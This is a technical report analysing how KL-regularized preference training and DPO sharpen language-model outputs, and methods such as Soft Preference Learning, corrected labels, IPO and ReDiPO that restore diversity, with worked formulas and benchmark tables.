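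Another problem with the OPT result is that its measure treats the reward divided by β as the preference to match. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference becomes a 98/2 target. Xiao and colleagues argue that a learned reward is imperfect and that dividing it by β may calibrate it, but matching a 98/2 target well wouldn't bring back the minority's answer.

The conditional method also lowered entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use as their measure of diversity. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on likely text, which is consistent with the formula. Thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 make sense only for single tokens, since a whole response almost never has so high a probability. Suppose one next token has a reference probability of 0.35, all the others are below a threshold of 0.3, and the rewards are equal. The likely token gets a weight of 1 while the others together keep 0.65, so an objective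 designed to preserve minority preferences raises the likely token's share from 35% to 61%.

These results are from 2024, on two models that are now old and small. Later work on preference matching has been mostly theoretical. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, studies Nash learning from human feedback, a method that replaces the reward with a two-player game between models over pairwise preferences. The paper proves that no smooth, learnable way of turning preferences into payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

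Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a related objective on real models. They added an entropy bonus to the reward, used no reference model, and trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts from TL;DR. At a learning rate that worked for KL-regularized training, all three models over-optimized, exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Lower learning rates stabilized the 1B and 6.9B models, but the 2.8B model never beat its supervised starting point. The 1B model improved just as much with the bonus set to zero.

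The entropy bonus was averaged per token, which made it much weaker than the preference-matching regularizer, and each setting was run only once. Still, the KL-regularized runs stayed stable, while the runs with only the entropy bonus did not. The reference model imposes its own proportions on the answers, but it also keeps the policy from drifting into text where the reward model is unreliable, and the entropy bonus alone didn't provide that protection.

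### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* keeps the reference model but reduces its influence. The KL penalty is the sum of two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π over the model's own responses, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the same responses. In ordinary training both have the weight β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy a weight a and the cross-entropy a weight b, and call the method Soft Preference Learning:

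maximize E[r(x, y)] + a · H(π) − b · H(π, π_ref)

For one prompt this is Σ π_i · (r_i − a log π_i + b log π_ref,i). As before, the derivative must be the same for every answer at the maximum:

r_i − a log π_i − a + b log π_ref,i = λ

Solving for log π_i gives (r_i + b log π_ref,i)/a plus a constant, so

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(b/a) · exp(r(x, y)/a)

The paper's appendix has a sign error in the intermediate steps, but its final formula is the same. Setting a = b = β gives ordinary KL-regularized training, and a = 1 with b = 0 gives the preference-matching objective.

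The method also has a DPO version, which trains on ordinary preference pairs:

L = −E log σ( a log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − b log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds implied by people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. They kept b at 0.1 and varied a. The table applies the formula to the 60/40 example with a reference model that gives A a 90% probability.

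| a | b | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 65.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% |

Raising a with b fixed gives the ordinary optimum raised to the power b/a and rescaled, so a/b works like a sampling temperature for whole responses. The usual temperature setting flattens each choice of next token separately, so a response of several hundred tokens has several hundred chances to include a bad one, and the rest of the response has to continue from it. Flattening the distribution over whole responses keeps their order, so the best response remains the most likely.

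### Experiments with the data held fixed

In the chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO and with their loss, using the same pairs and the same number of steps. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured quality by wins against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark, a separate reward model's scores, and cross-entropy with the reference model. They measured diversity by embedding distance and two ratings by a language model.

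Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of a quality and a diversity measure. When Slocum and colleagues combined DPO with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens, Soft Preference Learning beat every alternative on only six combinations. Its quality declined as a increased, but its responses never became mostly nonsensical, as DPO's did at high temperatures. The best results fell between ordinary training and a = 1, the setting that corresponds to proportional representation in their theory.

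A second experiment measured the harm more directly, using math problems with checkable answers. A Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback generated 128 solutions to each problem from GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH (harder competition-style problems). A problem counts as solved if any of its 128 solutions is right.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | a/b = 1.1 | a/b = 1.2 |
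|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K easy, 128 attempts | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

On easy questions, a single attempt is correct 34% of the time with ordinary DPO and 24% of the time with a/b = 1.1. With 128 attempts, that loss nearly disappears, and the success rate on hard GSM8K problems is almost ten points higher with a/b = 1.1. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. At N = 128, cutting p from 35% to 25% hardly matters, while raising it from 1% to 1.5% increases the chance of success from 72% to 86%.

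On the hard GSM8K problems, the average success rate of a single attempt fell, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded rose. This can happen only if the new loss spread success more evenly across the problems, including some that ordinary DPO almost never solved.

The gains are inconsistent, though. On hard GSM8K problems, a/b = 1.2 did worse than ordinary DPO, but on hard MATH problems it did best. With min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and Soft Preference Learning did better on hard MATH. These small changes in a also fall far short of preference matching. In the 60/40 example, a/b = 1.2 lowers A's share only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

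Slocum and colleagues also asked each model for 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. With a/b = 2, the model's positions varied more than those of the model trained with ordinary DPO, and the text stayed coherent. The researchers measured how much the positions varied but not whether their proportions matched those in any population, so the claim of proportional representation rests on the theory.

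These experiments show that changing the objective can restore variety while the labels stay the same. Flattening a distribution offsets sharpening from any source, including typicality bias in the labels, so the experiments don't show that the objective caused the loss of variety.

### When 60 to 40 is the wrong target

Labels record how often people prefer A to B but not why they disagree. If 80% of annotators choose the correct solution to a problem and 20% choose a wrong one by mistake, a preference-matching model gives the wrong solution 20% of the time. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, ordinary training gives the correct solution 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that sharpening works like a majority vote here, and suggest that this is why quality falls when a is large.

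This argument depends on whether a split in the labels is noise or a real difference in taste. Both teams cite a 37% rate of disagreement between annotators. Xiao and colleagues present it as evidence of diverse preferences, while Slocum and colleagues point to work that attributes much of it to random error. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would mean annotators split about 75/25 on each pair. A preference-matching model would then give the less popular response about a quarter of the time, which is desirable when the task is to write a metaphor but harmful when it is arithmetic.

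Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this by asking for a match only on prompts without a single correct answer. But nothing in their objective distinguishes those prompts from the rest. Repeated labels could help, since annotators would often reverse careless mistakes on a second look but keep choices that reflect a settled taste.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the KL penalty in the same way but lowered the weight on entropy to make the model sharper. They trained Mistral-7B and tested it mostly on tasks with checkable answers. With the entropy weight at 90% of the cross-entropy weight, output entropy fell from 1.32 to 1.11, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, and the share of instructions followed on IFEval rose from 59.6% to 60.9%. The GSM8K gain is about as large as the reported spread between runs. They also report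 better results than DPO on math tasks where only one of several attempts needs to be correct, so the benefit Slocum and colleagues found from flattening on such tasks may not be general.

Even when users disagree only on taste, always giving the most popular answer satisfies more of them than matching the split in their preferences. Suppose 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and each user gets one answer. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Matching becomes more attractive when users can ask again or want to see several options, or when it would be bad for everyone to receive the same answer.

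Xiao and colleagues use the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The chain needs to know whether its customers' preferences split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that gave the proportions would be more useful to the chain than one that recommended a dish at random in those proportions.

A 60/40 split can also describe quite different populations. Six people in ten may always want A and the rest always want B, or everyone may be nearly undecided. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a proposed requirement, group preference matching, that a model reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to the group's share of the population. This would protect a real minority, but developers would need to know each annotator's group, and a preference pair contains only two responses and a label.

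## Which labels would cancel the sharpening

Correcting typicality bias doesn't stop the objective from exaggerating real preferences, and changing the objective means abandoning the standard training recipe. A developer could instead keep the recipe and choose labels that counteract the sharpening. In the ideal case, for any distribution the developer wants, there is a set of labels that leads ordinary KL-regularized training to it.

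The labels follow from the closed-form optimum. Solving it for the reward gave r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) plus a constant, so to reach a chosen target distribution q we put q in place of π_opt:

r(x, y) = β · log( q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x)

The constant c(x) can take any value because it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. To check the formula, we can substitute this reward into the optimum. The factor exp(r/β) becomes q/π_ref times a constant, the reference probability cancels, and q remains.

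The Bradley-Terry model turns this reward into a win rate. For two answers A and B,

odds that A wins = [ (q_A/q_B) / (π_ref,A/π_ref,B) ]^β

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al.) uses the same relation in the other direction, to fit a model to human labels. Unless a paper is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations from these formulas.

In the 60/40 example with a reference model that gives A 90%, the target odds are 1.5 and the reference odds are 9, so training has to divide the odds by 6. This requires A to win 14.3% of comparisons at β = 1 and 45.5% at β = 0.1. The table gives the win rate A needs to end up with 60% of the outputs.

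| Reference model's share for A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 14.3% |
| 99% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 1.5% |

The labels match people's preferences in only one cell, where the reference model is evenly split and β = 1. At β = 0.1, even with an evenly split reference model, the labels must favor one answer 51% of the time, because training raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power.

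### One exponent for both remedies

The reward with typicality weight α and the objective with separate weights a (on entropy) and b (on cross-entropy) fit into one formula. If we put r_true + α log π_ref into the optimum for that objective, the powers of the reference probability combine:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^((α + b)/a) · exp( r_true(x, y)/a )

With a = b = β, the exponent is the usual 1 + α/β. Relabelling the data changes only α, not a or b, which the objective sets. If α = −β and the objective is unchanged, the exponent is zero and the reference model's proportions no longer affect the result, as when b = 0. Like the pairs that Samuel and colleagues built, such labels favour unusual answers, so they are overcorrected.

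The next table applies the formula to the same example, with a true preference of 60/40 and a reference share of 90%.

| Labels and objective | α | a | b | Exponent on π_ref | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels, ordinary objective | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | over 99.99% |
| Biased labels, more entropy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 94.7% |
| Corrected labels, ordinary objective | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.8% |
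| Overcorrected labels, ordinary objective | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Corrected labels, preference matching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Overcorrected labels with α = −β remove the pull towards the reference model but leave A at 98.3%, because the objective still divides the true reward by 0.1. A more negative α, about −0.27, would lower A to 60% on this prompt. But α has no effect on a prompt where the reference model is evenly split, so A would stay at 98.3% there.

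To match preferences on every prompt, the labels need a second change that shrinks the true reward gap by a factor of β. In terms of log odds, the full recipe is

new log odds = β · (log odds among people − log odds in the reference model)

For the example at β = 0.1, this is 0.1 × (0.41 − 2.20) = −0.18, which gives the earlier 45.5%. A developer can compute it from people's win rate and the two reference probabilities, all of which are available.

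The required labels become stranger with longer text. Suppose people like two answers equally well, but one is 20 tokens longer and the reference model therefore gives it a log probability that is 10 nats lower. For the trained model to give both answers equal probability, the longer one has to win 73% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 1. A model trained on many such labels could easily learn an unintended preference for longer answers.

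The recipe produces even worse labels for gibberish. Suppose people prefer a sensible answer to a nonsensical one 99.3% of the time, but the reference model gives the nonsensical answer a log probability 60 nats lower. At β = 0.1, the recipe then requires labeling the nonsensical answer as preferred in 99.6% of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues ran into the same failure when they removed the reference model from the objective, so a realistic target should change only the proportions among sensible answers.

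### A chosen target instead of a report

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes KL-penalized training as matching a target distribution. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. The paper separates choosing the target from approximating it, two steps that the usual description combines. Training can then go wrong because the target is wrong or because the model doesn't reach it.

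On this view, preference collapse under an exact reward is a fault in the target, so better optimization would only reproduce it more faithfully. The label formula repairs the target, but in a way a Bayesian would find odd. Evidence normally doesn't depend on the prior, whereas here the developer looks at the prior first and then chooses evidence that produces the desired posterior.

The labels therefore no longer reflect what people prefer. In the example, people choose A over B by 60 to 40, but in the dataset A loses slightly more often than it wins. A reward model fitted to that dataset would rank B above A, so it would be a poor tool for choosing the best of several drafts or evaluating another model.

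The labels are also specific to one training setup. If a developer makes labels for β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A 90%, then trains with β = 0.05, A gets 20% instead of the intended 60%. With β = 0.2, it gets 79%. If β stays at 0.1 but the reference model is a new checkpoint that gives A 95%, A ends at 76%. If the new checkpoint gives A 80%, A ends at 40%. An honest record of people's preferences would stay accurate through all of these changes, although a model trained on it would not match those preferences.

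Some training pipelines update the reference model during training. If the developer keeps the 45.5% labels and uses each trained model as the next reference, A's share falls from 90% to 60%, then to 20%, then to 4%. After the first round, the correct label is 50/50 because the reference model already matches the target.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study such loops more generally, including how models supply both the next reference model and the next responses to compare. They prove that when updates are aggressive and most responses come from the current model, the outputs can oscillate if preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) or collapse onto a few answers if preferences have a clear order. They also identify settings in which the process converges. Their main analysis uses a different loss from DPO, but they find similar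 behavior for DPO.

### How accurate the labels have to be

Near an even split, a small error in the win rate changes the trained model's log odds by about four times the error divided by β. At β = 0.1, a two-point error in the example changes the odds by a factor of about 2.2. If A wins 47.5% of comparisons instead of 45.5%, it makes up 77% of the outputs instead of 60%.

| β | Exact win rate for A | Share of A if the win rate is 2 points too low | Share of A if it is 2 points too high |
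|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 29.0% | 55% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 45.5% | 40% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 0.05% | 99.98% |

The last two rows cover the usual range of β. At the low end, the labels would have to be accurate to a small fraction of a point.

If annotators somehow learned to answer in the required proportions, estimating one win rate to within two points would still take about 2,400 comparisons of the same two answers. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is five points, and win rates within one standard error of the right value would give answer A a probability anywhere from 16% to 92%.

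Computing the labels from the recipe avoids this problem, because the recipe multiplies people's log odds by β and training then divides by β. An error of two points in the measured preference (62% instead of 60%) therefore shifts the trained model's preference by only two points.

The network still has to learn the computed labels precisely, but when β is small, the loss barely falls as it does so. In the example at β = 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair is 0.6931 before training and 0.6892 at the optimum, so moving from 90% to 60% lowers it by only 0.004. A model that stops at 77% has a loss just 0.0008 above the minimum. At β = 1, the same move lowers the loss by 0.28, about 70 times as much. With a small β, the training loss could therefore be close to its minimum while the model's proportions are still far from the target.

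### Pairs in which one answer always wins

The label formula requires win rates such as 45.5%, but most preference datasets record only a winner and a loser. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite reward gap. The gap stays infinite when divided by the KL weight β, so the optimal model never produces B, however large β is.

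The same is true of the DPO loss. For a one-sided pair the loss is −log σ(z), where z is β times the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the winner. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so it has no minimum. The weight β affects only how much the winner's log odds must rise to reach a given loss. To predict the label with 99% confidence, the model has to raise them by 4.6 nats at β = 1 and by 46 nats at β = 0.1.

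Labels can be one-sided even when annotators would not all agree. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80%, which a small sample can easily record as 100%. This happens 51% of the time with three comparisons and 33% with five. With one comparison per pair, which is common, every pair is one-sided.

The problem is worst for rare answers. If an unusual metaphor appears in only one pair of the dataset and loses there, nothing in the data limits how far training can lower its probability. Azar and colleagues note that such answers are common when the space of answers is large and the dataset is small. They add that RLHF with a separate reward model is partly protected, because in practice the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite values.

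One experiment used a toy problem with three possible answers, a separate parameter for each, and three observed comparisons that put the answers in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top answer at every regularization strength tested. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and a real run differs in two ways that help limit this collapse. Developers stop early, and a network shares its parameters across prompts, so similar pairs with opposite labels act somewhat like repeated votes on the same pair. The experiment shows where the loss leads without these two factors.

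Soft labels solve the problem inside the standard loss. If A wins a fraction p of comparisons, the pair contributes

−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z)

which has its minimum at σ(z) = p, a finite value whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues write the ideal form of the DPO loss in this way, with true win rates as the weights. A developer doesn't even need to modify the code, since repeating a pair with different winners has the same effect. In the example at β = 1, one copy in which A wins and six in which B wins lead to exactly 60%. At β = 0.1, five copies for A and six for B lead to 59%.

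Azar and colleagues prefer to change the loss. In identity preference optimization (IPO), the reward for an answer is its average win rate against the other answers in the data. This can't exceed one, so a unanimous label can't produce an infinite gap. For a single one-sided pair, IPO penalizes the squared difference between the winner's gain in log odds and 1/(2β). If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the answer that always wins gets 62% of the outputs at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The regularization works again, but the result is still close to collapse at the small β that DPO users favour.

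The bound also limits what corrective labels can achieve. With two answers, the reward gap in IPO is the win rate minus one half. Lowering A's probability from 90% to 60% at β = 0.1 requires labels in which A wins 32% of comparisons. No labels can reach that target if β is above about 0.28. At β = 1, for example, A keeps 84.5% even if B wins every comparison.

A fixed gap also leaves the trained odds dependent on the reference model, as a proof in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. When the loss pulls every pair towards the same finite gap, the trained odds equal the reference odds times a constant. Labels can cancel the dependence on the reference model only if they vary from pair to pair according to how strongly that model favours one response over the other.

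One-sided labels are sometimes right. Korbak and colleagues describe a target for a dialogue system that must never swear. Replies with a curse word get zero probability, and all others keep their proportions from the reference model. Pairwise labels matching this target would be unanimous when only one reply is acceptable and split 50/50 when both are. Such a dataset would remove the unacceptable replies and preserve the variety of the rest at any β. An ordinary dataset has a winner in every pair, even when both replies are fine.

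### Answers that the pairs leave out

The guarantee that some set of labels can produce any target distribution assumes that the model can set the probability of each response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) calls this the tabular case and states the equivalence between rewards and optimal models for it. A transformer has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the odds between two metaphors about time also changes its answers to other prompts. Korbak and colleagues also note that the target may lie outside what a language model can represent.

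The pairs also have to cover all the answers. Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers in which the data compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two but doesn't constrain the third, so infinitely many models minimize it. Labels could produce an exact 60/40 ratio between A and B while a third answer makes up 99% of the outputs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that in practice both IPO and DPO nearly always leave probabilities undetermined in this way, because datasets contain too few comparisons.

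Chen and colleagues show that the IPO optimum also depends on how often each pair is sampled, and that under certain conditions, sampling more of the better answers widens the gaps between them. The DPO optimum doesn't depend on sampling frequency when win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as those from the label formula do.

Suppose A beats B 60/40, a weak answer C loses to both at least 95% of the time, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. With these win rates and β = 0.1, how IPO divides outputs between A and B depends on how common C is in the sampled responses. The split is 56/44 if C makes up 90% of them, 67/33 if all three answers are equally common, and approaches 73/27 as C disappears. A model that has already improved will produce few weak answers, so a developer who builds new pairs from its responses would sharpen the choice between A and B without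 changing any labels.

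## ReDiPO: rebuilt preference pairs with ordinary DPO

Building pairs only from a model's own responses also leaves out answers the model almost never gives, and no labels can favor an answer that isn't in the pairs. Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that preference training in general works only on sampled responses, so their source limits what it can teach. Samuel and colleagues therefore take half of their candidate responses from the base model.

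ReDiPO (Recovering Distributional Diversity with Preference Optimization) builds new preference pairs and then runs standard DPO on them, with the instruct model as both the starting point and the reference model. Because the loss stays the same, ReDiPO is a more direct test of the view that mode collapse comes from preference data than a new objective or a new prompt could be.

### From 32 responses to a handful of pairs

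Samuel and colleagues took about 5,500 open questions, brainstorming requests and creative writing tasks from Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.

Raw base responses often ignore the request or drift into unrelated text, so the instruct model rewrites each one. It is instructed to keep the topic, answer, stance, tone and facts and improve only the writing. For example, a clumsy comparison of time to a rubber band should become a well-written one.

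One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model. The rewrite fully kept the original topic in 24 cases for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 21 for OLMo-3-7B and 15 for Qwen3-4B, and lost it completely in 4, 2 and 9 cases respectively. The team attributes most of Qwen's failures to empty or incoherent base responses. With nothing to preserve, the instruct model presumably wrote its own answer.

Two filters then remove poor candidate responses. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, judges whether each response is safe and rejects 1% to 2% of them. A reward model then scores how well each response follows the instruction, and the pipeline drops any response that scores below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. This second filter removes between 48% and 59% of the responses that reach it. The cutoff works as intended only when the average is positive. The scores have no natural zero, so the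 average can be negative, and an average of −10 would give a cutoff of −8.5, which is above the average.

A prompt stays in the dataset only if at least ten responses survive, including two that began as base responses.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 176,376 | 176,352 | 175,648 |
| Left after the safety filter | 174,542 | 172,766 | 173,534 |
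| Left after the quality filter | 90,431 | 77,017 | 71,203 |
| Prompts left | 3,452 | 3,095 | 1,925 |
| Final preference pairs | 31,185 | 25,577 | 15,957 |

LLaMA lost about two thirds of its prompts. Its base model was also the worst of the three at following instructions, so the method seems to need a base model that can at least roughly do the task.

The surviving responses get a diversity score based on their embeddings. For a response y, the score is

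D(y) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between y and any other response to the same prompt)

Samuel and colleagues define a response's marginal diversity as one minus its similarity to its closest neighbor. A river metaphor whose closest neighbor has a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.05, and a loom metaphor whose closest neighbor has a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.40. The score measures how isolated a response is, which isn't quite the same as how rare its idea is. If two nearly identical loom metaphors appear among thirty river metaphors, both score near zero.

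Two responses can form a pair if their reward scores differ by no more than 6, and the more isolated one becomes the preferred response. The pipeline ranks the possible pairs by how much the two responses differ in isolation, lets each response appear in at most 16 of them, and keeps the top 25%. This leaves eight or nine pairs per prompt.

A tolerance of 6 is generous. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 6 means that the better response wins 99.8% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues caution that the number is meaningful only relative to the spread of the scores, but in some of their pairs the preferred response may well be clearly worse.

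### Where the labels would lead if training ran to the end

These labels overcorrect for typicality bias by favoring rare answers, which is the only way labels can bring those answers back. ReDiPO starts from an instruct model that has already collapsed. Labels that only removed the bias would record ties between equally good answers, and ties would preserve the collapse.

ReDiPO's labels are also much stronger than they need to be. Suppose the instruct model compares time to a river 98% of the time and to a loom 2% of the time, and a developer wants a 60/40 split. At β = 0.03, which ReDiPO uses for Qwen and OLMo, the loom answer has to be preferred in only 52.6% of its comparisons with the river answer. ReDiPO labels the more isolated answer as preferred in every pair.

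Label smoothing softens this a little. Training treats each label as having a 5% chance of being wrong, which gives the loss a finite minimum. At that minimum, the log odds of the preferred answer have risen by 2.94/β, which is 98 nats at β = 0.03 and 29 nats at β = 0.1, the value used for LLaMA. Moving from a 98/2 split to a 60/40 split takes only 3.5 nats.

The pairs for each prompt also follow a single ranking, because every response has one isolation score and the response with the higher score is always preferred. In the toy experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO on a consistent ranking put all the probability on the top answer. With enough training, ReDiPO's labels could therefore make the model collapse onto the most isolated answer instead of the most typical one.

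Samuel and colleagues stop training well before that. They make one pass through the pairs and choose the checkpoint with the most varied answers to 100 validation prompts, as long as its instruction-following and safety scores haven't fallen too far. The most isolated answer differs from prompt to prompt, so the network probably learns to spread its answers out in general before it can memorize particular winners. The closed-form optimum doesn't describe this stage of training, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

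### How much variety came back

The main test is distinct_10 on the 100 hand-written prompts in NoveltyBench, which ask for things like a roll of an imaginary die, a fact with many right answers, a riddle or a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, answered the prompts themselves. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, eight of them named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed responses.

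The DPO column in the table is a control. It uses the same loss and number of training steps as ReDiPO, but its preferred responses are simply those with the higher instruction-following reward. DivPO is an earlier method of choosing diverse pairs. The last column gives ReDiPO's gain over the instruct model as a share of the gap between the instruct and base models.

| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO | Share of the loss regained |
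|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 72% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 62% |

Samuel and colleagues report gains of 134%, 33% and 44% relative to the instruct models. Qwen did best by that measure because its instruct model had so little variety to begin with, but it regained the smallest share of the variety it had lost.

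The effect of the pairs is clearest on LLaMA, where ordinary DPO on quality-ranked pairs lowered distinct_10 from 5.16 to 3.67, while ReDiPO's pairs raised it to 7.42. So even at a small β, DPO can make a model's answers less or more diverse, depending on which responses the pairs mark as preferred.

The 95% intervals extend about half a point either side of each score, and ReDiPO's don't overlap with those of the instruct model or any other trained version. But these intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the benchmark results. The team trained each version once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

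The base model's score is also an imperfect ceiling. LLaMA's base model satisfied the constraints in only 9% of IFEval prompts, so some of its 8.79 distinct answers were probably useless, and a model with its mode collapse fully undone might score well below 8.79. Samuel and colleagues report only the count of distinct answers, not NoveltyBench's utility measure, which also reflects quality.

Some of the gain is visible in the outputs. When prompted ten times to name one style of combat sport, the LLaMA instruct model gave boxing eight times, and after ordinary DPO it gave boxing all ten times. The ReDiPO model gave boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each.

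Length doesn't seem to explain the gains. ReDiPO's answers on NoveltyBench were about a quarter longer than the instruct model's for Qwen and OLMo, and longer answers have more room to differ. But LLaMA's answers stayed the same length, and ordinary DPO made OLMo's answers even longer but less varied.

The team also gave the instruct models three different system prompts that requested uncommon answers and averaged the results. This raised distinct_10 to 3.75 for Qwen and 6.34 for OLMo, but did almost nothing for LLaMA (5.21). It was a weak baseline, because Zhang and colleagues had already found that asking for unique answers helps only marginally. They also found that asking for a different answer each time, with the previous ones in view, brought three leading models roughly level with the human group. The ReDiPO experiments don't include that approach or verbalized sampling. ReDiPO's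 advantage over both is that users don't have to do anything.

### Effects on instruction following and safety

Four benchmarks check whether the model is still a good assistant. In MT-Bench, another language model scores answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. IFEval gives the share of prompts for which a response meets every explicit constraint. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to difficult requests with GPT-4o's answers. HarmBench gives the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, so a lower score is better.

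| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 7.45 | 81.7% | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ReDiPO | 7.04 | 81.2% | 28.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruct | 6.92 | 82.3% | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B, ReDiPO | 6.96 | 84.3% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruct | 6.48 | 74.3% | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ReDiPO | 6.59 | 68.4% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

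These changes are small except for Qwen's drop of 0.41 on MT-Bench and LLaMA's drop of almost six points on IFEval. LLaMA's IFEval score fell even further with ordinary DPO (to 64.5%) and DivPO (to 60.4%), so additional preference training on these prompts seems to weaken its instruction following somewhat, whichever pairs are used.

HarmBench scores improved on all three models, but by less than the margins of error of about two to five points. The comparison with the other trained versions is more convincing. On LLaMA, ordinary DPO turned 40 of the instruct model's safe responses into unsafe ones, DivPO turned 23, and ReDiPO turned 7.

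On IFEval, Arena-Hard and HarmBench, every model gave only its most likely response, while on NoveltyBench responses were sampled at temperature 1. The first three benchmarks therefore show that ReDiPO's top answer stayed about as good and as safe as before, but they show much less about the rarer answers that ReDiPO makes more common.

### Removing one step at a time

Samuel and colleagues repeated the OLMo-3-7B experiment with one part of the pipeline removed. The last column shows what share of the full method's gain over the instruct model remained without that part.

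| Version | distinct_10 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.43 | 100% |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 88% |
| No reward tolerance in pairing | 7.18 | 87% |
| No rewriting of base responses | 6.64 | 58% |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 10% |
| Instruct model, no new training | 5.57 | 0% |

Most of ReDiPO's effect comes from choosing pairs by isolation. With random pairs, DPO on the same filtered responses barely changed the model. We would expect this if the winners were also chosen at random, because 50/50 labels imply a reward gap of zero.

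Without rewriting, the model kept a little over half of the gain. The quality filter presumably removed many of the raw base responses, and the rest had a style that the instruct model would rarely produce.

Removing either of the two quality controls barely changed variety, with differences well within the margin of error. The team argues that these steps protect quality, because the MT-Bench score fell to 6.71 without the filter and 6.89 without the tolerance. But the full method scored 7.05 in the ablation table and 6.96 in the main results, and the margin of error is about 0.35, so the evidence that the quality controls matter is thin, at least on this model.

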